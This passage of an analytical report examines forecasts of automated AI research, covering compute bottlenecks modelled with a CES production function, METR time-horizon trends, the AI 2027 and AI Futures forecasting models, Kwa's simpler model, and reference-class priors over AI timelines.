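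Suppose automated researchers got a new model only once every three months, with everything else in the example unchanged. Nine doublings would then take a bit over two years instead of 17 months. Growth would still speed up from one model to the next, but the delay would matter increasingly over time. The historical data on papers and training efficiency do not show how far companies could shorten this delay, because human researchers did not have to wait for a new model before doing more research.

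## Estimating whether computing power would hold back automated research

When a company automates its research, it gains a great many researchers but no new chips. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so most of the added researchers might have to wait to use them. In that case, an r above 1 might not be enough for an explosion, because r describes what happens when research effort as a whole grows, not just the number of researchers.

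In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson considers the argument that limited computing power would hold back automated research one of the strongest objections to a software-driven explosion. Good researchers can waste fewer experiments, but only up to a point.

### A ceiling on the pace of progress

Economists often describe two inputs that partly replace each other with the constant-elasticity production function. For AI research it is

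Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

- Y is the pace of software progress.
- K is computing power for experiments and L is research labor. All three are set to 1 today.
- α is the weight of computing power. At α = 0.5, 1 percent more computing power helps as much today as 1 percent more labor.
- ρ says how easily one input can replace the other.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, which Kwa applied to coding, equals 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). If computing power gets 1 percent cheaper relative to labor, a cost-minimizing company will use about σ percent more of it per researcher. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative and the inputs are complements, so a shortage of one limits how much more of the other can raise output.

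Take ρ = −0.2 and α = 0.5. As L grows without limit, L^(−0.2) shrinks to zero, and with K still at 1 the formula becomes

Y = 0.5^(1/−0.2) = 2^5 = 32

Unlimited labor, however smart or fast, would therefore make progress about 30 times faster and no more. The ceiling depends heavily on ρ:

| ρ | σ | Pace with 10 times the labor | 100 times | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
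| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | 316 | no limit |

A ceiling of 32 would allow AI 2027's speedup of 25 but not its later speedups of 250 and 2,000. Progress would also slow again near the ceiling, as ideas became harder to find.

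The ceiling is proportional to K, and AI researchers run on chips that could otherwise run experiments. If a company moved half of its experimental computing power to running AI researchers, the ceiling would fall from 32 to 16. Companies have begun shifting computing power in this way. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

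*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models only the computing power that runs AI researchers, and finds an intelligence explosion in 49 percent of simulations. Tadepalli states that the model does not cover shortages of computing power for experiments or training, so the 49 percent figure assumes that no such shortage holds back research.

Estimates of ρ from the rest of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between 2 and 100. Researchers at Epoch AI used an estimate from American manufacturing, where σ was 0.7, and concluded that an explosion would end early. But nobody knows whether AI research resembles manufacturing in this respect.

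### Four companies and two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ for AI companies themselves in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* In their model, if σ is above 1, r only has to exceed 1 for an explosion. If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1/(1 − α), where α is the weight of computing power, or 3 if that weight is two-thirds. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find over time, in which case a fixed staff of humans could set one off. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

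They collected 27 observations from between 2014 and 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek. They measured labor by total headcount because their source did not separate researchers from other staff. Wages come from financial statements where these exist and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. The price of computing power is the rental price of the chips each company was probably using.

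If companies choose the cheapest mix of inputs, their response to price changes shows how easily they can substitute computing power for labor (the elasticity of substitution, σ). Computing power became much cheaper relative to labor over the decade, and companies used far more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu used this change to estimate a σ of 2.58, which implies that labor and computing power are good substitutes.

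The second version of the model assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, so its input is the number of experiments a company can run at the scale of its biggest training runs. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

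A simplified example shows how the same record can produce both answers. Suppose wages stay the same, computing power gets 10 times cheaper, and a company gives each researcher 100 times as much of it. The relative price changed 10-fold and the quantity 100-fold, so

σ = log 100 ÷ log 10 = 2

Now suppose the company's largest training run also grew 100-fold. An experiment on that scale needs 100 times the computing power, at a tenth of the price per unit, so it costs 10 times as much as before. Each researcher can still run the same number of these experiments despite the higher cost, so σ = 0.

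### What 27 observations can decide

The gap between the two estimates is larger than the uncertainty in either. With standard errors that allow for mistakes in the data, the 95 percent interval is about 1.3 to 3.9 for the first estimate and −0.9 to 0.7 for the second. The first interval is entirely above 1 and the second is entirely below it. More observations of the same kind would narrow both intervals but would not show which version of the model to believe.

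Whitfill and Wu give one reason to doubt the first version. If raw computing power were the right input, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely. However, the first version uses better data.

Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio that the news site The Information had reported for OpenAI's spending in 2024. In the second version, this assumption gives every company the same number of frontier-scale experiments in every year. Once the calculation also controls for training compute, the only variation left to explain is in headcounts, so the estimate of −0.10 reflects only how hiring moved with prices. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed.

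In the simplified example, suppose the number of frontier-scale experiments per researcher had fallen tenfold instead of staying the same. Each researcher would then have had only 10 times as much computing power, and both methods would give σ = 1. Davidson thinks the number of such experiments did fall worldwide over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the supply of AI chips. If the same happened inside these four companies, the first estimate is too high and the second too low.

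Later evidence casts doubt on the ratio. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs accounted for 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research and development computing power in 2024. Everything else therefore cost about nine times as much as those runs, not a third as much. Part of the discrepancy probably comes from different definitions of training, and a constant error would not affect σ. But the share was 12.3 percent at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6 percent at its competitor MiniMax, and no figures show how it changed from year to year at any of the three companies.

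The 27 observations are also less independent than they look. All four companies faced falling chip prices and built larger models over time, so most of the variation comes from one shared trend. DeepMind's 11 observations alone give estimates of 2.30 and −0.01, nearly the same as those from the full sample.

The first estimate is less stable than Whitfill and Wu suggest when they report similar results in every check they tried. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onward, and the standard error is 0.67, so σ could easily be below 1. When they calculate the price of computing power differently, the estimate falls to 0.89, which makes the inputs complements. With equal weights, a σ of 0.89 puts the ceiling at about 300. The ceiling is 14 if σ is one standard error lower, and there is practically no ceiling if σ is one standard error higher.

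Whitfill and Wu were later among the economists who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which describes these findings as inconclusive.

### Why a shortage might come late

Davidson distrusts the estimates from other industries for three reasons. They usually come from settings in which the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by orders of magnitude. They measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. And they tend to show weaker bottlenecks over longer periods, perhaps because companies need time to reorganize around a new mix of inputs. A factory might take years to reorganize, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could do it in days or weeks.

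Davidson also estimates ρ by judging which ceilings are plausible, and this is the main basis for the preferred range of −0.2 to 0. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labor, such as running smaller experiments or stopping bad ones early, Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. The ceiling is easier to think about than ρ but no better observed, so this method still relies on a guess.

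Within that range, according to Forethought, a shortage of computing power makes little difference until labor has grown about 100,000-fold, but the table shows an earlier effect. With 100 times the labor, progress is 6 times faster at ρ = −0.2 and 10 times faster at ρ = 0. With 1,000 times the labor, it is 10 times faster at ρ = −0.2 and 32 times faster at ρ = 0. Progress would still be very fast in that case, but a forecaster who ignored the shortage would overestimate its speed by a factor of three.

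There may also be no ceiling, because better software lets the same hardware run more experiments as well as more AI researchers. If doubling software efficiency doubles both, neither input is fixed, and an r above 1 is enough for an explosion whatever the value of ρ. This argument fails if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training run, because a company with fixed hardware can run only a limited number of those.

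Davidson doubts that a shortage of frontier-scale experiments would hold back progress in algorithms, since the number of such experiments has fallen for a decade without slowing it. This is good evidence against a σ near zero but weaker evidence against a ρ of −0.2, because the growing number of researchers could have made up for the missing experiments.

Davidson estimated a 10 to 40 percent chance of an intelligence explosion despite bottlenecks in computing power, defining an explosion as a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute in under a year with no new hardware.

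### Whether labor and computing power are in balance today

All the ceilings in the table assume that α is 0.5. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* objected that this treats today's mix of labor and computing power as balanced. The commenter imagined a world with today's chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times slower than a typical employee of an AI company. Someone in that world who assumed that their own mix was balanced and that ρ was −0.4 would conclude that billions of superintelligent researchers could make progress only a few times faster than Bob, but real companies already make progress much faster than that.

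Davidson defended the assumption by pointing out that companies pay very high salaries for top researchers, while those researchers keep asking for more computing power. Extra amounts of either input must therefore still be valuable. This rules out a world like Bob's, but it leaves a wide range for α, and the ceiling is sensitive to it:

| Weight of computing power (α) | Ceiling at ρ = −0.4 | Ceiling at ρ = −0.2 |
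|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 16 | 243 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 32 |
| 2/3 | 3 | 8 |

If companies divide their budgets efficiently, α equals computing power's share of research spending. Using Ho and Whitfill's figure of two-thirds for OpenAI would lower the ceiling from 30-fold to 8-fold. The starting mix does matter, as the objection says, but correcting for it may lower the ceiling.

The commenter, however, used historical growth to argue against a computing bottleneck. Since AlexNet, the computing power available for AI experiments has grown about 100-million-fold, while the research workforce has grown only 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If the two were poor substitutes, one of them should have become a hard limit by now. Davidson accepted this as an argument against a low ρ for raw computing power, but found it less convincing for frontier-scale experiments, whose number has changed much less. They therefore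 disagree about how large an experiment must be to be useful, and Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ on the same point.

### Observations that would separate the views

The recent acceleration at Anthropic cannot show how much computing power would hold back automated research. With equal weights, doubling the pace of progress takes 4 times the labor at ρ = 0, 4.5 times at −0.2 and 5.2 times at −0.4, and nobody can measure research labor precisely enough to tell these apart. METR's finding of no significant bottleneck in the next 12 months is compatible with all three values, and Infobae reports that METR had no confidence in that finding. The three cases would be easy to distinguish if a company made progress five times faster, which would take 25, 55 or about 1,700 times the labor.

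*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. This is one of its cheaper tests, but it has the same problem. Doubling the researchers would speed up progress by 41 percent at ρ = 0, 40 percent at −0.2 and 38 percent at −0.4. These figures are so close that a survey would provide almost no information about ρ, though it might give a useful estimate of α.

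Experiments with AI labor could cover a much wider range. A company could give a research problem to 10, 100 and 1,000 times as many AI agents while keeping the computing power for experiments fixed. If progress leveled off, the cause might be too little computing power, but *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives duplicated work as another possible limit. Repeating the test with more computing power would help to separate the two causes. If progress sped up again, computing power was the limit, and if it didn't, the agents were probably duplicating each other's work.

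Ho and Whitfill propose assigning computing budgets to researchers at random, and testing how well algorithms developed in small training runs work in large ones. The second proposal most directly addresses how large experiments need to be. Researchers could look for improvements using a hundredth, a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the computing power of a frontier training run, and check which ones still help at full scale. Gundlach's comparison of the transformer with the LSTM suggests that small experiments can identify the better design but greatly understate its advantage.

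This test would need repeating with successive generations of AI models. In Whitfill and Wu's model, learning from experiments a thousand times smaller than the frontier removes the bottleneck only if that factor keeps rising as AI researchers improve. Each full-scale check needs enough computing power for a frontier training run, which only a few companies have.

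## Extrapolating capability trends to a date for automation

A shortage of computing power can hold back automated research only once AI is able to do the research. To estimate when AI will reach that point, forecasters usually pick a measure of AI capability, extend its trend, and see when it reaches the level they think automation requires. The most popular measure is METR's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate.

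### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on most of them, in more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a few seconds, and the longest takes about 30 hours. They then ran 13 AI models from 2019 to 2025 on the same tasks and used a program to score the results.

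For each model, the researchers fitted a curve that relates success to task length. It has the form

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and k says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Horizons at 80 percent success were about five times shorter, which corresponds to a k of 0.86. On that curve, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would complete four in five ten-minute tasks and one in eight eight-hour tasks. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them.

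Between 2019 and early 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. Other estimates for the period since 2024 range from three to four months, though at first they relied on only six models. GPT-5 reached a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 (*tdko's shortform*), and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 49 minutes that November.

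An AI model's time horizon depends on whose working time METR counts. When METR tried its method on fixes to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, so the same model can have a horizon of one hour or ten. Kwa and colleagues reply that a constant error matters little when growth is exponential. If every horizon were ten times too long, the trend would reach any given length 3.3 doublings later, which is 23 months at the old pace and 13 at the new one.

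Errors that vary along the scale are more serious. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend can seem to speed up just because models have reached a range where longer tasks are barely harder.

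### Few tasks at the top

*The Autonomous Frontier* gives a 95 percent interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The top of that range is about 11 times the bottom, or about three and a half doublings.

The interval is so wide because the original collection had few long tasks. Its hardest research problems were the seven in RE-Bench, a set of machine learning projects that each take an expert about eight hours. If a model solves four of the seven, and the seven are a random sample of eight-hour tasks, the model's true success rate on such tasks could be anywhere from 18 to 90 percent. More attempts at the same seven would not narrow this range much, because the uncertainty comes mainly from having so few tasks.

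The fitted curve can also give a better model a shorter horizon. If a model improves only at short tasks, the curve becomes steeper, and the point where it crosses 50 percent can move to a shorter task length.

Adding longer tasks takes a lot of expert time, since timing one person on a month-long task takes a month. In December 2025 Kokotajlo worried that METR would have nearly stopped measuring horizons by 2027, when forecasters would most need to know whether the trend was bending upward. METR still measures them, but its latest update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, along with some that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI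 Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

Horizons on real work seem to be shorter than on METR's tasks. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46 percent of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help, up from 23 percent in March. For four- to eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent, as reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Fitting METR's curve to these rates, using the middle of each time range, gives a horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The horizon therefore doubled every five months, but by October it had only reached GPT-5's level on METR's tasks 14 months earlier.

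At 80 percent success, the same two curves show hardly any growth, from 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. Two points are too few to fit a curve reliably, and 16 minutes is well outside the range of the data. But the result agrees with Naam, who argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. A constant lag of 14 months would delay automation by 14 months, but if reliability is growing more slowly, as Naam thinks, the delay increases the further ahead one forecasts.

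### From hours to months

The basic extrapolation takes one line:

time until the milestone = doubling time × log₂(required horizon ÷ current horizon)

Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes in November 2025. A six-month project takes about 1,000 hours, at 167 working hours a month, which is 208 times as long, or 7.7 doublings. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, it would reach 1,000 hours in May 2030. If it doubles every four months, it would do so in June 2028.

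| Required horizon | Doublings | Date if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5.1 | November 2028 | August 2027 |
| 6 months | 7.7 | May 2030 | June 2028 |
| 1 year | 8.7 | December 2030 | October 2028 |
| 3 years | 10.3 | November 2031 | April 2029 |
| 10 years | 12.0 | November 2032 | November 2029 |

Moving the starting value from one end of its interval to the other shifts each date in the last column by up to 14 months and each date in the second-to-last column by up to two years.

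Better measurement would narrow that interval and the range of doubling times, but it would not establish what horizon is required. Nobody knows what length of test task corresponds to replacing a company's programmers, and forecasters choose very different values. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project cut its requirement from three years to one. According to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), this change and faster growth in the horizon helped move Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. At a four-month doubling time, the lower requirement alone brings the forecast forward by about six months.

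### AI 2027's two methods

The AI 2027 timelines supplement (April 2025) used two methods to estimate when a superhuman coder would arrive. Its main forecasters were Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic.

Their first method extrapolates the trend in AI's time horizon. They started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80 percent reliability and estimated when it would reach the level of a superhuman coder, which Jurkovic put at a month and a half and Lifland at ten years. They gave about 40 percent probability to exponential growth with a doubling time of 4.5 months, and about the same to faster growth, with each doubling taking 10 percent less time than the last. They then moved the date earlier because they expected AI to speed up its own development, and added a few months for the coder to become cheap enough to run.

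The forecasters preferred their second method, "benchmarks and gaps". They first estimate when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, then add time for each way in which real work is harder than the test, such as larger codebases and slower feedback. This directly addresses the weakness of extrapolating a benchmark, but the forecasters have to judge how long each gap will take to close.

Forecasters at FutureSearch adapted these models and expected later dates, citing research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Jurkovic gradually moved their forecasts toward those later dates during 2025. In early 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier again.

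### A curve that reaches infinity

In June 2025 a computational physicist who had worked through the supplement's code published a long critique. The main target was the faster curve, which the supplement described in words but not with an equation. If the first doubling takes T months and each one takes 10 percent less time than the last, then n doublings take

T × (1 − 0.9^n) ÷ 0.1

This never exceeds 10T, or 45 months, however large n gets. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon in under four years, wherever it starts. It takes 37 months to reach ten years from a starting horizon of 15 minutes, and just under 45 months from 15 nanoseconds. If the AI of 2025 had a time horizon sixty billion times shorter, the curve would predict a superhuman coder only eight months later.

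If the starting point hardly affects a model's forecast, the data about current AI contribute little to it. The forecast depends almost entirely on the first doubling time and the 10 percent, and the original simulation treated the 10 percent as exactly known.

The data available at the time could not show which curve was right. After nine months, the exponential curve reaches 60 minutes and the faster one 65, a difference well within METR's confidence intervals. After three years, the exponential curve reaches 64 hours and the faster one about 10,000 hours, or five working years. Many other curves would fit the same points but bend at different times.

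The physicist also disputed the supplement's reasons for the faster curve. One reason was that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them. The physicist objected that this would mean the earlier models were built longer before their release dates, so true progress was slower than it looked. Another reason was that going from one-month to two-month tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. The physicist doubted this because an amateur with tutorials might manage a week-long job, but a year-long job needs real experience.

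The critique also found places where the write-up misdescribed the code, so readers who judged the forecast by its text were judging a somewhat different model.

Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before publication and accepted parts of it. He agreed to drop the argument about release dates, and a revised version of the model treated the 10 percent as uncertain. He still disagreed about method. The AI Futures Project's main defense of a faster curve is that an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If such a system ever exists, the trend has to reach infinity on some date. This is a good argument that the curve will eventually bend upward, but not that it will do so in 2026 rather than 2046.

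The first new data supported the critic. A graph of AI 2027's faster curve projected an 80 percent time horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. In August 2025, GPT-5's horizon was 25 minutes, which tdko took as strong evidence against the curve.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the group replaced the supplement with the AI Futures Model, which simulates AI development in three stages. The first ends with an automated coder and the second with a superhuman AI researcher. In the third, AI systems improve themselves until they approach the limits of intelligence.

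Only the first stage uses the time horizon. The forecaster picks the horizon an automated coder would need and estimates the effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) required to reach it. The simulation then calculates when a leading company will have that much, given its chips, staff and help from AI. This improves on extrapolating the time horizon by date because it can account for slower growth in chips and staff.

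With median settings, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old model's faster case to December 2031. About two of those five years came from a lower estimate of how much early AI speeds up research. The old model's calculation of this speedup had a bug, and its builders had unknowingly assumed that software progress never gets harder. Slower expected growth in staff and computing power added about a year, and so did counting the computing power that experiments need. New parameter estimates added the last year. Most of the revision therefore came from rethinking the model rather than from new observations of AI.

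The new model kept the assumption that most affected the old one's forecasts. This is a parameter called the doubling difficulty growth factor, which sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before. Suppose an automated coder is 12 doublings away and the first takes four months. If every doubling takes as long as the first, the wait is four years. If each takes 10 percent less time than the last, the wait is 2.4 years, and if each takes 10 percent more, it is just over seven. According to Kwa, who built a simpler alternative, plausible values of this one parameter can move the full model's forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

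### Eight parameters instead of 33

Kwa's model, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026), does without the time horizon and has 8 parameters where the AI Futures Model has 33. It follows the share f of AI research tasks that AI can do. As effective compute grows, the odds of automation rise as a power of it:

f ÷ (1 − f) = (C × S ÷ E)^v

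- C is computing power and S is software efficiency.
- E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks.
- v says how quickly automation follows from more capable AI.

People do only the tasks that AI cannot, so L people do the work of L ÷ (1 − f). This larger effective staff improves S according to an equation similar to the one used to estimate r.

A shortcut gives nearly the same date as the simulation. Kwa guesses that f was between 25 and 50 percent in January 2026. Going from the middle of that range to 99 percent multiplies the odds by 165. With a middling value for v, that takes about a two-million-fold increase in effective compute. Kwa has software efficiency growing 5-fold a year at the start and computing power 2.6-fold, for a total of 13-fold, so the increase would take

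ln(2,000,000) ÷ ln(13) ≈ 5.7 years

which ends in late 2031. The simulation, which includes both the help from automation and the growing difficulty of new ideas, has a median in 2032. The shortcut also shows what matters most. At the two ends of Kwa's range for v, it gives early 2029 and the spring of 2034.

Kwa's model assumes that AI never does quite all of the work and that nothing can make up for the tasks it can't do, and it leaves out superhuman research taste. These assumptions delay automation, but the model still reaches 99 percent automation in the early 2030s. Kwa therefore concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

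That conclusion is overconfident. The exception for hitting a wall removes many of the futures in which automation comes late. In the rest, Kwa finds that a date after 2036 requires both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns. The simulation rarely combines the two because it draws them independently. The combination would be more common if the last tasks resist automation for the same reason that new ideas get harder to find. The simulation also limits how slow automation can be. At that limit, effective compute has to grow 67-fold for f to rise from 50 to 73 percent. If it had to grow 400-fold, the shortcut would give late 2037.

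No data rule that out. Kwa calls the parameter values educated guesses and says the whole model took about 15 hours. Kwa would like to test it on the years before 2026, but AI automated so little research before 2025 that those years provide almost no data for such a test.

### From time horizons to uplift

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had largely come around to Kwa's view of the time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that forecasting from it has "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows which horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would do. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, which has a more natural finish line. They assume that the gain above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months for the gain, and an automated coder at an uplift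 of 20. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, so the wait is

5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months

and the automated coder arrives in May 2028.

The endpoint is clearer, but the current uplift is uncertain. METR's second trial suggested an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, probably an underestimate, while Anthropic's staff reported 4. With the other two values unchanged, the automated coder arrives in spring 2030 if today's uplift is 1.04 and in September 2027 if it is 4. The doubling time comes mainly from surveys of the same staff, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. Kokotajlo lengthened it to 3.5 months because the latest model was unusually strong for its date, and then to 5 out of deference to colleagues. If staff always exaggerate their gains by the same factor, the doubling time is still right, but if they exaggerate more as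 the tools get more impressive, it is too short.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead found that time horizons, uplift and company revenue all gave Kokotajlo similar dates, and thought this somewhat encouraging. But the methods are not independent, since each only sets the effective compute that an automated coder needs, and the same simulation then converts it into a date. Their overall forecasts were still far apart:

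| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three used the same model and much the same evidence. They nearly agree on how soon automation could come, but differ by 40 years on how late it could come.

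### The November 2026 update

Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher had been about 2030, and Kokotajlo had given a 50 percent chance of it happening before 2029. Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted that it would probably happen during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

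The biggest single reason was METR's report on Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November. They then forecast the superhuman researcher in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
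|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Speedup gained per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in self-reported uplift | mid-2028 |

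The earliest date is the least secure. If a model gave an event less than a 4 percent chance and the event happened, the simulations that match it mostly have extreme settings, so they go on to predict extreme speed. Those settings may be right, but the model could also be wrong in some other way, or the measurement could be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for an explanation and came to no strong conclusion. When they also required the simulations to show a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's progress had sped up only 1.3-fold. If AI caused 80 percent of that, its contribution would be about 1.24-fold, which would have been much less improbable under the model.

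The other methods avoid this problem but depend heavily on Anthropic. Its staff supplied the self-reports, the company supplied the automation levels, and METR measured the acceleration there using evidence that outsiders mostly cannot see.

The forecast date also depends on the choice of curve. Anthropic's figures for the share of research that AI did with only high-level supervision are 1 percent in March 2026 and 26 percent in August. A straight line through these two points reaches 100 percent in November 2027, while an S-shaped curve like Kwa's reaches 99 percent in April 2027. Neither curve accounts for the possibility that the last few percent are the hardest.

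Zvi Mowshowitz thought the update went in the right direction but too far, and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. Mowshowitz also thought much of the change was overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing faster internal progress for months. On that view, estimates jumped in November partly because forecasters had given too little weight to earlier evidence.

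## Using other technologies and fields as reference classes

Trend forecasts depend on recent figures from a few AI companies. A forecaster who uses a reference class leaves out such details and counts how often comparable past cases succeeded. If 3 of 20 comparable projects succeeded within ten years, the forecast is a 15 percent chance of success in that time. The result depends on which cases are included, and different forecasters can defend very different choices.

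### Counting the years without success

No one has ever fully automated AI research, so the only record is one of failures. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what such a record implies with the example of the sunrise: if all we know is that the sun has risen on every day so far, how likely is it to rise tomorrow? Laplace's rule of succession assumes that each trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that every value of this chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. After n failures and no successes, the probability of at least one success in the next k trials is

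k ÷ (n + k + 1)

AI became a field of research at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Counting each year since then as a failed trial gives n = 70, so the probability of full automation within the next ten years is 10 ÷ 81, or about 12 percent. But a forecaster could reasonably argue that failures in the 1960s are weak evidence about neural networks, and start counting in 2012, the year of AlexNet. This change in start year, with no disagreement about the facts, reduces n to 14 and raises the probability to 10 ÷ 25, or 40 percent.

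Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, traces this problem to the rule's starting assumption. The report concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a person. Laplace's rule, applied in 1956, would have given a 50 percent chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91 percent in the first ten. That is too optimistic for an ambitious project, and a forecaster who starts there will still be too optimistic after decades of failure.

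Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the probability of success on the first trial. If it is 1/N, the formula becomes

k ÷ (N + n + k − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case N = 2. A first-trial probability of 1/300 means that success has even odds of taking about three centuries. Using the formula for full automation of AI research within ten years gives:

| First-trial probability | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 |
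|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 40% |
| 1/50 | 8% | 14% |
| 1/100 | 6% | 8% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

At 1/300 the start date hardly matters, because someone who expected a long wait learns little from a few more decades of failure. The forecast now depends mostly on the first-trial probability, which Davidson estimates from four other reference classes:

| Reference class | First-trial probability | How informative Davidson finds it |
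|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field set out to build | above 1/3000; perhaps 1/300 or 1/50 | most |
| Developments that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100, or below 1/300 | weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | least |

The evidence in each class is thin. For the first class, Davidson lists 11 successes that took a median of 75 years, but the list leaves out fields that failed. The limit of 1/130 depends on the assumption that history contains two transformative developments. Davidson calls all four arguments fairly weak, thinks a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more, and settles on about 1/300.

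One reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the framework, called it useless because research has no clear "first trial". Davidson argues that the trials need not be real. The framework and a model in which researchers had to complete several steps in order gave yearly probabilities within a factor of two of each other after a few decades.

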